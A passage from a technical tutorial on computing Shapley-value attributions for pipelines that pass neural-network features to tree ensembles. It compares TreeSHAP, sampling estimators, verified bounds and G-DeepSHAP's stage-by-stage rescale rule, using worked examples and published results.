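The classifier must also be able to undo the mix, which ordinary trees cannot do exactly because each split tests only one feature. The test "$h_1 > 0.5$", for example, becomes "$u_1 + u_2 > 1$", which involves two. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022) uses trees that split on weighted sums of features, and these can undo any linear mix by changing their weights. XGBoost would need the unmixing step as a separate part of the classifier, since retraining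 it directly on the mixed features would give a somewhat different model.

Ordinary data preparation can also change attributions a great deal while hardly affecting predictions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests binning, which replaces each value of a numerical feature with one representative value for its range. Binning changed the predicted class in only 0.8 to 5.8% of cases but materially changed the SHAP attributions in a large majority. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, had already found such changes with the trained classifier held fixed. The invariance proofs do not apply here because binning discards information. However, the ranking of features by importance barely changed, so the effect is smaller than the thought experiment about mixing features might suggest.

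### Why learned features can still be worth explaining

One can reply that the learned features are real intermediate quantities. The model in the running example computes $h_1$ and $h_2$, and nobody has to explain it in terms of $u_1$ and $u_2$. An engineer who maintains the classifier may want to remove features it never uses, or find out whether it relies on the image or the age column. Feature-level TreeSHAP is the right tool for this work because these questions are about this particular classifier with these particular inputs.

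Experiments by Hada and colleagues support this reply. They took 8,192 values from the last convolutional layer of VGG16, an image network, and trained a tree on them to distinguish 16 kinds of object. The tree used 1,366 of the values and had a test error of 7.9%, close to the network's 6.8%. They used the tree's weights to work out which values to set to zero inside the original network to force or prevent a particular prediction. About 10 to 40 values were typically enough, and the network then behaved as intended for most images.

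Learned features therefore affect predictions, and one can intervene on them. But setting a weighted combination of features to zero would be just as real an intervention, so the experiment does not show that individual features are the only sensible units. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) assigns credit to combinations of a network's activations instead of to single units. A feature-level explanation is correct for a particular extractor and classifier, but may not hold for another pair that makes identical predictions.

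Grouping features removes some of the arbitrariness, as it did for the two housing columns in the loan model. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when two image features and the patient's age are all on. The image gets ⅔ if its features count separately, but ½ if someone mixes them so that one carries the entire change. If the image features switch together as one input, the image gets ½ both before and after the mixing. Treating the image as one input is therefore safer than adding up its features' attributions when comparing an image with a questionnaire.

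### Features with names

Since the choice of features is partly free, one can try to choose features that people understand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations $a$ of a layer in a larger network as a much longer list $s$, in which nearly every number is zero:

$$s = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

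Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and $\hat{a}$ is the approximate reconstruction of the original activations. Training minimises the squared error of $\hat{a}$ plus a penalty on the size of the numbers in $s$, which keeps most of them at zero. This is meant to make each number in $s$ stand for one recognisable thing.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this technique to build a detector of AI-generated text in five steps:

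1. They ran each text through Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, and recorded its activations at four layers.
2. A sparse autoencoder at each layer turned the activations into 16,384 features. For every feature, they kept the highest value it reached anywhere in the text.
3. A second language model looked at ten documents in which a feature was active to different degrees and wrote a description of at most 20 words.
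4. To test the description, they gave it to the model with 50 documents and asked how active the feature was in each. The rank correlation between the guesses and the true activity is the feature's score, and they kept features that scored at least 0.7.
5. They trained a logistic regression on the remaining features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

A feature's contribution to the output, in log-odds, is simply its weight times its value. This is also its Shapley value against a baseline of zero, so there is no need for TreeSHAP. For comparison, the authors trained XGBoost on the same features. The F1 scores below, as percentages, are for autoencoders that they tuned on texts from the detection task:

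| Detector | Same sources as training | New sources | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, trained as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Counts of punctuation, word types etc., logistic regression | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Named features, logistic regression | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Named features, XGBoost | 93.6 | 90.5 | 91.6 |

The named features were somewhat less accurate than the neural detector on familiar kinds of text, but they did much better on new ones. With these features, XGBoost did little better than a linear model, which suggests that the features act mostly independently of one another. Someone who wants readable explanations therefore loses almost nothing by replacing the trees with a linear model. Trees helped much more with the simple counts, raising the score on familiar sources from 77.9 to 87.1.

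The explanations are still long. On average, about 101 features contributed to each document's prediction, slightly more than the target of 30 to 100. Another version, with autoencoders trained on the neural detector's own activations, used only about 42, but its F1 score on new sources was 75.4, about as poor as the neural detector's.

Editing the texts provided another test of the names. A language model was asked to rewrite a document to remove only the feature that a description named. The test was whether the detector's output changed as much as the feature's contribution predicted. For the version in the table, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.54 on general texts and 0.80 on peer reviews of scientific papers. The edits to the general texts were not very precise. On average, they changed the target feature by 0.37 of its typical value and the other active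 features by 0.14.

A name can pass the first test and still be too broad. Dugan and colleagues point out that a feature might respond to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. For some features, they had language models turn the descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect, and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

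The detector's interface highlights the words at which each feature is active. But in a language model, the activation at one word also depends on the words before it, so the highlighted words are not necessarily the ones that caused the activation. Attributing the prediction to the words themselves takes a separate step. The autoencoders also fail to reproduce 11 to 15% of the variance in the activations of the untuned Gemma model. The explanation of the new detector is still just as exact, because that detector uses only the autoencoder features, but the missing variance would matter if someone used the same features to explain a classifier that works on the original activations.

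### Activation maps weighted by Shapley values

For images, a heatmap can take the place of a name. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of activation maps, coarse grids that record how strongly the network detects some pattern at each place in the picture. Class activation mapping adds these maps together with weights:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Bigr).$$

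Here $A_k$ is the $k$-th map and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. The program then enlarges $L$ to the size of the picture. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, use Shapley values as the weights. They treat each map as one input, remove it by setting its values to zero, and estimate the Shapley values from a sample of random orderings of the maps.

They tested the heatmaps by dimming each picture everywhere except where its heatmap was bright. On 1,000 photographs, with 100 random orders per photograph, the network's confidence fell by an average of 27.5%, compared with 31.9% for Grad-CAM, an older method that takes its weights from gradients. The Shapley-weighted maps were therefore somewhat better at finding the regions the network needed. They also describe a much faster version that estimates the weights with DeepLIFT. This version gives exact Shapley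 values if the rest of the network is linear, and it gave close estimates in their tests. For a network followed by trees, TreeSHAP could supply the weights instead when each learned feature is the average of one map, as is common in image networks.

These experiments measure how well the weights approximate Shapley values and how much the highlighted regions matter to the network. They do not test the assumption that each map represents a distinct meaningful pattern, and the maps have no names that could be checked against the image. The heatmap also loses the efficiency property, because its brightness depends on the size of each map's activations as well as on the map's Shapley value. A map with a Shapley value of ½ adds 5 to the total brightness if its activations sum to 10, but only 1 if they sum to 2. The final ReLU then removes any negative values.

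For each kind of object, Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, trained an XGBoost model on numbers derived from an image network's activation maps and gradients, then used the model's SHAP values to weight the maps. The XGBoost model predicts whether the network has misclassified the picture, not which object it shows. Dammu and Shah nevertheless interpret the bright regions of the weighted maps as the proper parts of the object, and treat a large difference from the Grad-CAM heatmap as a sign that the network relied on something else. In pictures of racquets, for example, the network appeared to rely on the tennis court.

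The XGBoost models predicted misclassification with an average accuracy of 95 to 99.9%, depending on the dataset, but this accuracy does not show whether the heatmaps were interpreted correctly. The method flagged potential problems of this kind in roughly 35 to 40% of the test pictures. Dammu and Shah did not have people check how many were real, and left that to future work.

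## Treating the whole pipeline as one function

An explanation in terms of pixels or words has to account for both the neural network and the trees. The simplest way to do this is to write a short function that takes a raw input, runs the extractor, passes the learned features to the trees and returns the result. This function can be treated as an ordinary model $f(x)$, so every model-agnostic method works on it. These methods only supply inputs and record outputs, so they need no gradient, and it does not matter how many pixels affect a split.

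The function can include any other step between the data and the decision. For example, if a lender converts a boosted-tree score into a rank, the function can return the rank, which TreeSHAP cannot explain. Attributions for a probability generally differ from attributions for the corresponding log-odds, so the choice of output matters. Someone must also be able to run both stages together, which is impossible when two firms each keep their stage private.

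### The running example in six orders

With three inputs, we can list every order of switching and record the change in the output at each input:

| Order of switching | Change at $x_1$ | Change at $x_2$ | Change at $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
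| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

The output is 1 only when all three inputs are on, so in any ordering the last input added gets all the credit. The end-to-end Shapley values are therefore ⅓ each. TreeSHAP gave ½ to $h_2$, a copy of $x_3$, because it divided the same increase between two learned features instead of three raw inputs.

Equal shares do not show how the inputs work together. If the model returned 1 whenever at least one input was on, the first input in each ordering would get all the credit, and each input's average would again be ⅓.

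### Four ways to query the pipeline

Permutation sampling replaces the full list of orders with a random sample. In IME, the version that Štrumbelj and Kononenko developed, one draws a random order and a random baseline and builds two versions of the case. Both have actual values for the inputs that precede input $i$ in the order and baseline values for those that follow it. They differ only at $i$ itself. The estimate is the average difference in output over $M$ draws:

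$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl[v_m(P_m \cup \{i\}) - v_m(P_m)\bigr].$$

Here $P_m$ is the set of inputs before $i$ in the $m$-th order, and $v_m(S)$ is the pipeline's output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest come from the $m$-th baseline. One separate draw for each of $d$ inputs takes $2d$ runs of the pipeline. Going through a whole order and changing one input at a time from its baseline value to its actual value takes only $d + 1$ runs and gives a difference for every input.

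KernelSHAP turns the task into a regression. It approximates the output by a sum with one term for each input that is on, as Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) explain in *PolySHAP*. The coefficients are the attributions, and they minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} \frac{1}{\binom{d-2}{|S|-1}}\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

subject to efficiency, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. With all subsets included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, even when a sum describes the model badly. In the running example, the six subsets between none and all have weight 1 and output 0. Attributions of ⅓ each leave a squared error of 5/3, while ½, ½ and 0 leave 2. In practice, KernelSHAP queries the pipeline on a random sample of subsets and solves the regression on those.

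LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, also fits a linear model to randomly masked versions of the case, weighting each version by its similarity to the original. It usually keeps only a few inputs, and the coefficients need not add up to any particular total. Fitting all eight combinations in the running example with equal weights gives each input a coefficient of ¼. If the weight halves with every input that is off, each coefficient is 4/9.

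Occlusion replaces one input, or one patch of an image, with its baseline value and records how far the output falls. This takes only $d + 1$ runs, but it misses inputs that can substitute for each other. Suppose the extractor computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, so either input is enough to pass the split. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both 0, although their Shapley values are ⅙ each.

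For the original running example, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Attribution of each input | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (the target of IME and KernelSHAP) | ⅓ | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | ¼ | ¾ |
| LIME, weight halves for each input that is off | 4/9 | 1⅓ |
| Occlusion | 1 | 3 |

### What one explanation costs

Running the extractor takes almost all the computing time in an end-to-end explanation, because each query changes the raw input and the network has to run again. For a tiny image of 28 by 28 pixels, $d$ is 784. The table below counts extractor runs for permutation sampling and assumes 10 milliseconds per run, without the speed-up from processing many images at once.

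| | 784 pixels | 50 regions |
|---|---|---|
| One order, one baseline | 785 runs | 51 runs |
| 100 baselines, one order each | 78,500 runs (13 minutes) | 5,100 runs (51 seconds) |
| 100 baselines, ten orders each | 785,000 runs (2.2 hours) | 51,000 runs (8.5 minutes) |

KernelSHAP has similar costs. It averages each subset's output over all the baselines, so 1,000 subsets and 100 baselines take 100,000 runs.

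Grouping pixels into 50 regions cuts the computation for each order about 15-fold. It can also reduce the number of orders needed. Suppose the output makes a single jump, as a tree's output can, and each pixel is equally likely to trigger it. Each pixel's Shapley value is then 1/784 of the jump, but any one order assigns it either all of the jump or none. After 1,000 orders, the typical error is 89% of the Shapley value. With 50 regions it is 22%, and matching that accuracy for single pixels would take 16 times as many orders. In this example, grouping therefore reduces the total computation for the same accuracy about 250-fold.

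The drawback is that the attributions describe regions instead of individual inputs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the running example form one region, that region gets ½ and $x_3$ gets the other ½. If all three inputs are treated separately, $x_1$ and $x_2$ get ⅔ in total. The attributions can also depend on where the regions' borders lie.

A program can also avoid some computation when a model combines an image with ordinary columns. Switching a patient's age between its actual and baseline values does not affect the image, so the program can store the learned features for each masked image and rerun only the trees. If the whole image counts as one input, the extractor processes only the actual image and one image per baseline. Each learned feature then depends on a single input, and Laberge and Pequignot's extension of TreeSHAP computes the exact Shapley values.

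### Sampling error and how to report it

A permutation estimate averages $M$ independent draws, one per order, so its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{M}$. In the running example, each draw for $x_1$ is 1 with probability ⅓ and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is 0.47. After 100 orders, the standard error is 0.047, and a report could give the attribution as 0.33 ± 0.09 at 95% confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. KernelSHAP estimates are not simple averages like this, but *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that their sampling errors approach a normal distribution. The paper still recommends permutation sampling because of its other accuracy results.

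The choice of baselines also causes variation. Changing the set of 100 baselines changes the exact Shapley values, so sampling more orders cannot remove this variation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures how much such choices matter. It explains the whole pipeline, $f(x) = g(T(x))$, where $T$ scales numbers and encodes categories, so the same code works for XGBoost, other tree-based models and neural networks. Because $T$ is not a neural extractor, the study covers instability in wrapped pipelines generally, not in composed models specifically.

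The researchers explained each case five times with the same model, drawing 100 new background cases (baselines) each time. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset with ten columns, the most important column differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, the figures were 4.4% and 5.9%. KernelSHAP's budget of 1,024 subsets covered every combination of the ten columns, so the disagreement on the large dataset must come from the choice of background cases.

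The attributions changed very little, but when several inputs have nearly equal attributions, a small change is enough to reorder them. The top three columns differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background cases and in 19% with 1,600, which required 16 times as many model queries.

Replacing the background cases with 100 cluster centres made repeated runs agree much better, but the resulting explanations differed from those computed with the full training set. For a decision tree, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly chosen background cases. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is accurate.

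Confident predictions can also have unstable explanations. In one example, the model gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no two of the five runs had the same top three columns. The study recommends reporting the spread, as in these rows for that applicant:

| Column | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
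| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

Depending on the run, existing credits could have appeared to be a main reason for this applicant's refusal or to have hardly mattered. A useful report therefore gives the number of baselines, how they were chosen, the number of queries, and the spread over several runs. Five runs require five times as much computation as one, and a single run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, even with only ten columns of data and no image network.

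### Getting more from each query

Paired sampling is the easiest improvement. Whenever a program queries a subset, it also queries the complement, which switches on exactly the inputs that were off. In permutation sampling, the program follows each order with its reverse. The product $x_1 x_2$ has only two orders, so a single pair gives the exact answer. The running example involves three inputs at once, so one pair is not enough, but pairing still halves the number of runs needed for a given accuracy. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives the same estimates as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of inputs.

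They also show that adding such terms for larger groups of inputs improves accuracy further. However, the regression needs more queries than it has terms. Using 50 regions gives 1,275 terms for single regions and pairs, while using 784 pixels would give more than 300,000.

Another approach is to train a second, temporary tree ensemble on the sampled queries. Its inputs are the on-off switches of the raw inputs, and its target is the pipeline's output. Since each split tests a single switch, an algorithm like TreeSHAP can compute the ensemble's Shapley values exactly. The ensemble only approximates the pipeline, so *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) uses sampling to correct for the difference between their outputs. In a recent benchmark, Fumagalli and colleagues count this method among the most accurate, alongside permutation sampling,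 KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP. LeverageSHAP is a variant of KernelSHAP that samples all subset sizes equally often.

That ranking may not hold for composed models. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) checked three of these estimators against exact values for neural networks. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, but the tree-based estimator's accuracy varied widely between datasets. The results could differ for a pipeline that ends in trees, so it is worth comparing estimators on a few cases where the number of groups is small enough to compute exact values.

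According to *Adalina* (2026), KernelSHAP needs at worst on the order of $n \log n$ queries to keep its total error below a fixed limit, where $n$ is the number of inputs. The paper's own method lowers this bound to the order of $n$. Going from 784 pixels to 50 regions lowers the first bound by a factor of about 27 and the second by about 16.

The estimators described so far choose subsets without using earlier results. *ShaplEIG* (2026) fits a statistical model to the outputs seen so far and queries the subset that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. This is useful when only a few queries are possible, for instance when a company charges for every run of a large network. But the calculations between queries can take hours or days. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. It models only the difference between each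 subset's output and its complement's, which is all that Shapley values depend on, and refits the model less often.

Given the same total time, their method is more accurate on average than the best non-adaptive estimators when each query takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries are enough. Queries to composed models easily take that long. With 100 baselines and 10 milliseconds per extractor run, averaging the output for one subset takes one second.

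### Training a network to produce the explanations

Someone who needs many explanations can train a network to predict the attributions directly. FastSHAP is the best-known method of this kind. As Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) set out in *OperatorSHAP*, it trains an explainer $\Phi_\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\Phi_{\theta,i}(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

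where $v_x(S)$ is the output for case $x$ with the inputs in $S$ on, minus the output at the baseline. This is KernelSHAP's regression, but across many cases at once. After training, a single run of the explainer gives all the attributions for a new case, and a final adjustment makes them add up correctly.

The jumps in the trees' output do not prevent training the explainer, because training needs the derivative with respect to the explainer's parameters $\theta$, not the derivative of the pipeline. The computation moves to the training phase. If training takes 10 million pipeline runs, it saves runs overall after about 2,000 explanations that would otherwise have needed 5,100 runs each.

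A trained explainer gives no standard error for an individual case, and it can be wrong for cases unlike its training data. One can check it against careful sampling estimates for a few dozen cases. The explainer also has to be retrained when the pipeline changes. The original FastSHAP requires every case to have the same set of inputs. Stiller and colleagues remove that restriction for networks that model physical systems, where the measuring points can differ from case to case.

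### Provable bounds

Sampling can only say how large the error probably is. Boetius and colleagues compute upper and lower limits that are certain to contain the exact Shapley value. Their method, VeriSHAP, divides the subsets into branches, each of which fixes some inputs as on and others as off and leaves the rest open. It then calculates a range that must contain the effect of switching on input $i$ for every subset in the branch. If a branch fixes $s$ inputs, $r$ of them as on, its total weight in the Shapley formula is

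$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

Adding up the weighted lower ends of the ranges gives a lower limit, and adding up the weighted upper ends gives an upper limit. The program keeps splitting branches until the limits are close enough. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with the image divided into 64 squares, it found the exact values in 34 seconds. It could handle the more than $10^{19}$ subsets because the output stayed constant over large groups of them. On tabular data, it found exact values for up to 25 columns and close limits for one dataset with 60, but it failed to find close limits for three datasets with fewer columns.

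The paper covers only neural networks, but its proofs would also apply to a network followed by trees. They require a range that always contains the true output and shrinks to a single value once every input is fixed. Trees can provide such a range because the network's range for each learned feature determines which leaves a case could reach in each tree. Adding up the smallest reachable leaf value from each tree gives the lower end of the output's range, and adding up the largest gives the upper end.

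We can try this for $x_1$ in the running example. Before we fix $x_2$ or $x_3$, switching on $x_1$ could change the output by anything from 0 to 1, so the first limits are 0 and 1. The cases with $x_2$ off carry half the total weight. In these cases, $h_1$ is 0 whatever $x_1$ is, so the effect is 0 and the upper limit drops to ½. Splitting the other half on $x_3$ gives a branch of weight ⅙ with effect 0 and a branch of weight ⅓ with effect 1, so both limits become ⅓.

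Real pipelines would be difficult because the ranges would be wide. The method would treat the learned features as independent, although the same pixels determine many of them, and would treat the trees separately, although they test the same features. If the ranges straddled many thresholds, many leaves would stay reachable in each tree, and the program might have to split almost down to single subsets. Image extractors are also usually much larger than the networks in the paper. An extension is therefore possible in principle, but would probably work only for small extractors and a few dozen groups of inputs.

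### Hospital records as one list of inputs

*Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (Rugolon, Randl and colleagues, 2026) applies SHAP to a model that predicts, a month ahead, whether a patient's cancer will spread. The data came from 3,890 patients with breast, colon, lung or prostate cancer at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. Separate neural networks encode four kinds of hospital data: the patient's background and other illnesses, laboratory results, medicines, and clinical notes. A final network combines their outputs. The model has no trees, but an end-to-end method would work the same way if it did.

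SHAP takes one flat list of inputs, so the researchers placed all the data in a single sequence, with ∞ between different kinds of data and −∞ between repeated measurements. Every word fragment in the notes and every point in a time series became a separate input, so 20 notes of 100 fragments each would already give 2,000 inputs. The researchers do not say which SHAP estimator they used, so the size of the sampling error is unclear.

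Clinical notes mattered most for colon and lung cancer, background and other illnesses for breast cancer, and medicines for prostate cancer. These results can be traced to particular words and measurements, unlike attributions for learned features. The most important inputs varied considerably between patients.

To test the attributions, the researchers masked inputs from the most to the least important and then in the opposite order. For colon, lung and prostate cancer, the output changed faster when they masked the most important inputs first. For breast cancer, it changed at almost the same rate in either order. They conclude that the information in the breast cancer data is spread evenly over many inputs. SHAP's ranking for this model could also have been mostly noise, and the test cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

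### Masked inputs unlike the training data

Every method in this section runs the pipeline on inputs that mix actual and baseline values. A photograph with half its regions blacked out, for example, resembles nothing in the training data. The extractor may return unusual learned features for it, and the trees then have to classify values unlike any they were trained on.

Suppose a pipeline takes two neighbouring pixels and computes two learned features, the difference $|x_1 - x_2|$ and the brightness $x_1$. In the training pictures, neighbouring pixels never differ by more than 0.3. The tree outputs 1 if the difference is above 0.2 and $x_1$ is above 0.5, so it outputs 0 for both the explained input (0.9, 0.9) and the baseline (0, 0). Shapley values also depend on the output for mixed inputs such as (0.9, 0), which keeps $x_1$ and replaces $x_2$ with its baseline value. The difference there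 is 0.9, three times the largest in training, but it passes the 0.2 threshold just as an ordinary sharp edge would, and the tree outputs 1. The Shapley values are therefore ½ for $x_1$ and −½ for $x_2$, entirely because of an edge that the masking created.

The output doesn't show this, because a tree ensemble always returns a sum of its existing leaf values, which looks as plausible for a meaningless picture as for any other. Such pictures also carry most of the weight in the calculation. Shapley values give every subset size the same total weight, so with 50 regions, 80% of the weight falls on comparisons in which 5 to 44 regions are already on.

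These attributions arguably describe what the pipeline computes correctly, and an engineer looking for faults may want to know that it reacts to artificial edges. But a doctor who asks why the model flagged a particular scan wants to know how it responds to real scans. A simple check for unrealistic inputs is to run the extractor on a few hundred masked inputs and count how many learned features fall outside their range in the training data. Even if none do, the masked inputs may still be unrealistic, because individually normal values can form a combination that never occurs.

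One remedy is to fill the gaps with realistic content, for example by using a generative model to complete the missing part of a picture. This adds a second large model to every query, and any errors it makes affect the attributions. Filling the gaps this way also changes $v(S)$ to an average over matching cases, which can give credit to inputs the pipeline does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi found that, for a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten inputs, this definition gave non-zero attributions to all seven unused inputs.

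Using matching cases from the training data avoids the generative model, but continuous data rarely contain exact matches. If no other case shares any value with the case being explained, every input receives the same attribution whatever the model does, as with the rare case (5, 5) earlier. Sundararajan and Najmi tried accepting approximate matches, but the attributions changed with the tolerance, and there was no clear way to choose it.

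For medical records, the code for a missing value can serve as the baseline. Rugolon and colleagues used −1 for laboratory tests that a patient did not have in a given month, so this value appeared in their model's training data. They also used missing-value codes to mask inputs in their evaluation. But the absence of a test can carry information, since doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well. Masking a result may therefore make the patient look healthier instead of removing the information.

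Using cases similar to the explained input as baselines also makes the mixtures more realistic, without an extra model. But values that the baselines share with the input get no credit, however much the pipeline relies on them. The pipeline's outputs for the baselines and the input may also differ so little that there is hardly anything to attribute. With photographs, even a close match can leave visible seams where regions of the two images meet.

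Finally, one can add masked cases to the second stage's training data. This takes fairly little compute because the extractor stays frozen, and the trees learn to classify incomplete inputs from their extracted features. The attributions then describe the retrained classifier, so they explain the system's actual decisions only if that classifier replaces the old one.

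## Passing attributions back one stage at a time

Stage-by-stage attribution explains the trees with a method made for trees and the network with a method made for networks, then combines the results. It doesn't need thousands of pipeline runs or half-masked images. G-DeepSHAP (Generalized DeepSHAP), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses TreeSHAP for the trees and DeepLIFT for the network. The network processes only the explained input and whole baseline cases, although TreeSHAP still mixes their learned features.

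### One baseline, two stages

For a single baseline $x'$, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the extractor on the explained input and on the baseline, and record the change in each learned feature, $\Delta h_j = h_j(x) - h_j(x')$.
2. Run TreeSHAP on the trees with $h(x')$ as the baseline. This gives each learned feature a credit $\psi_j$.
3. Divide each credit by the change in that feature to get the credit per unit of change.
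4. Use DeepLIFT to attribute $\Delta h_j$ to the raw inputs. Multiply each input's part, $c_{ij}$, by the credit per unit, and add up the results over all learned features.

As a formula, raw input $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\,\frac{\psi_j}{\Delta h_j}.$$

The ratio $c_{ij}/\Delta h_j$ is the input's share of the change in feature $j$. The formula therefore divides each learned feature's credit among the raw inputs in proportion to their contributions to its change. Chen and colleagues call this the generalised rescale rule.

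In the running example, TreeSHAP gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ a credit of ½ each. The sum inside $h_1$, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, goes from −1 to 1, while the ReLU's output goes from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's multiplier is therefore ½, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ each account for half of the change in $h_1$.

| Learned feature | Change | Credit | Credit per unit | Part due to $x_1$ | Part due to $x_2$ | Part due to $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
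| $h_1$ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each part by the credit per unit gives ¼ for $x_1$, ¼ for $x_2$ and ½ for $x_3$. These add up to 1, as they should, but they differ from the end-to-end Shapley values, which were ⅓ each.

If a learned feature does not change, step 3 would divide by zero, so the rule sets the ratio to 0 and the feature passes nothing back. Very small changes can make the attributions too large to be useful. Suppose a feature rises by 0.1 because one input adds 5 and another subtracts 4.9. If this rise crosses a threshold and gives the feature a credit of ½, the two inputs receive 25 and −24.5. These still add up to ½, but neither number does much to explain an output between 0 and 1. The problem is unusual because a small change rarely crosses a threshold in the trees, so the feature's credit is usually 0.

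### Longer chains and the proof of efficiency

The same rule works for any number of models in a row. Call them $g_1, \dots, g_k$, and let $\Delta^i_b$ be the change in output $b$ of model $g_i$ between the baseline and the explained input. Let $A^i_{ab}$ be the part of that change that a suitable method attributes to input $a$ of the same model. The last model has only one output, so its attributions are $A^k_a$. The calculation starts there and works backwards:

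$$\psi^k_a = A^k_a, \qquad \psi^i_a = \sum_b A^i_{ab}\,\frac{\psi^{i+1}_b}{\Delta^i_b} \quad \text{for } i = k-1, \dots, 1.$$

The attributions of the raw inputs are $\psi^1$. To prove that they have the efficiency property, assume that the method for each model has it, so that $\sum_a A^i_{ab} = \Delta^i_b$. Adding up the attributions at stage $i$ then gives

$$\sum_a \psi^i_a = \sum_b \Bigl(\sum_a A^i_{ab}\Bigr)\frac{\psi^{i+1}_b}{\Delta^i_b} = \sum_b \psi^{i+1}_b.$$

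The total at every stage is therefore the same as at the last stage, where it is $f(x) - f(x')$.

The cancellation fails where $\Delta^i_b$ is 0. The rule drops the credit of such a feature, so the total is preserved only if that credit was already 0. The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes only that each method has the efficiency property, which does not guarantee this. The methods they chose do guarantee it, because TreeSHAP with an explicit baseline and DeepLIFT both give zero credit to a feature that has the same value in both cases. The version of TreeSHAP that weights branches by training cases can give such a feature credit, which would then be missing from the total.

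The attributions at each stage add up to the same total, so the intermediate ones also explain the prediction. In their preprint, Chen and colleagues used boosted trees to combine the predictions of five neural networks that each estimated a person's risk of death. The intermediate attributions showed that a high estimate from one of the networks lowered the final prediction, which attributions for the raw inputs alone would not have shown.

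### From DeepLIFT to G-DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT already divides changes in this way inside a network. G-DeepSHAP treats a whole tree ensemble as one more step, with a multiplier of $\psi_j/\Delta h_j$ for each learned feature.

Chen and colleagues interpret DeepLIFT's rules as approximations to Shapley values. The approximation divides the inputs of a nonlinear function into a few sets, computes exact Shapley values for the sets, and splits each set's value among its members in proportion to their contributions. The rescale rule puts all inputs in one set. RevealCancel, DeepLIFT's other rule, separates the inputs that increase the function's argument from those that decrease it. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, the rescale rule gives 2 and −1, while RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5, the exact Shapley values. More sets would improve the approximation, but the computation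 grows exponentially with their number.

Also in 2017, Lundberg and Lee proposed DeepSHAP to bring DeepLIFT closer to Shapley values. Their description was brief and informal, according to Chen and colleagues, who take the method to be DeepLIFT with the average of the baseline cases as its single baseline. G-DeepSHAP instead applies the rule to each baseline separately and averages the resulting attributions. (The preprint calls the new method DeepSHAP as well, so the name can refer to either.)

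Averaging the baselines first changes the result, as it did with the product function earlier. Suppose the running example has two baselines, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0):

| Baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of these attributions | ⅛ | ⅛ | ¾ |
| Averaged baseline (½, ½, 0) | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

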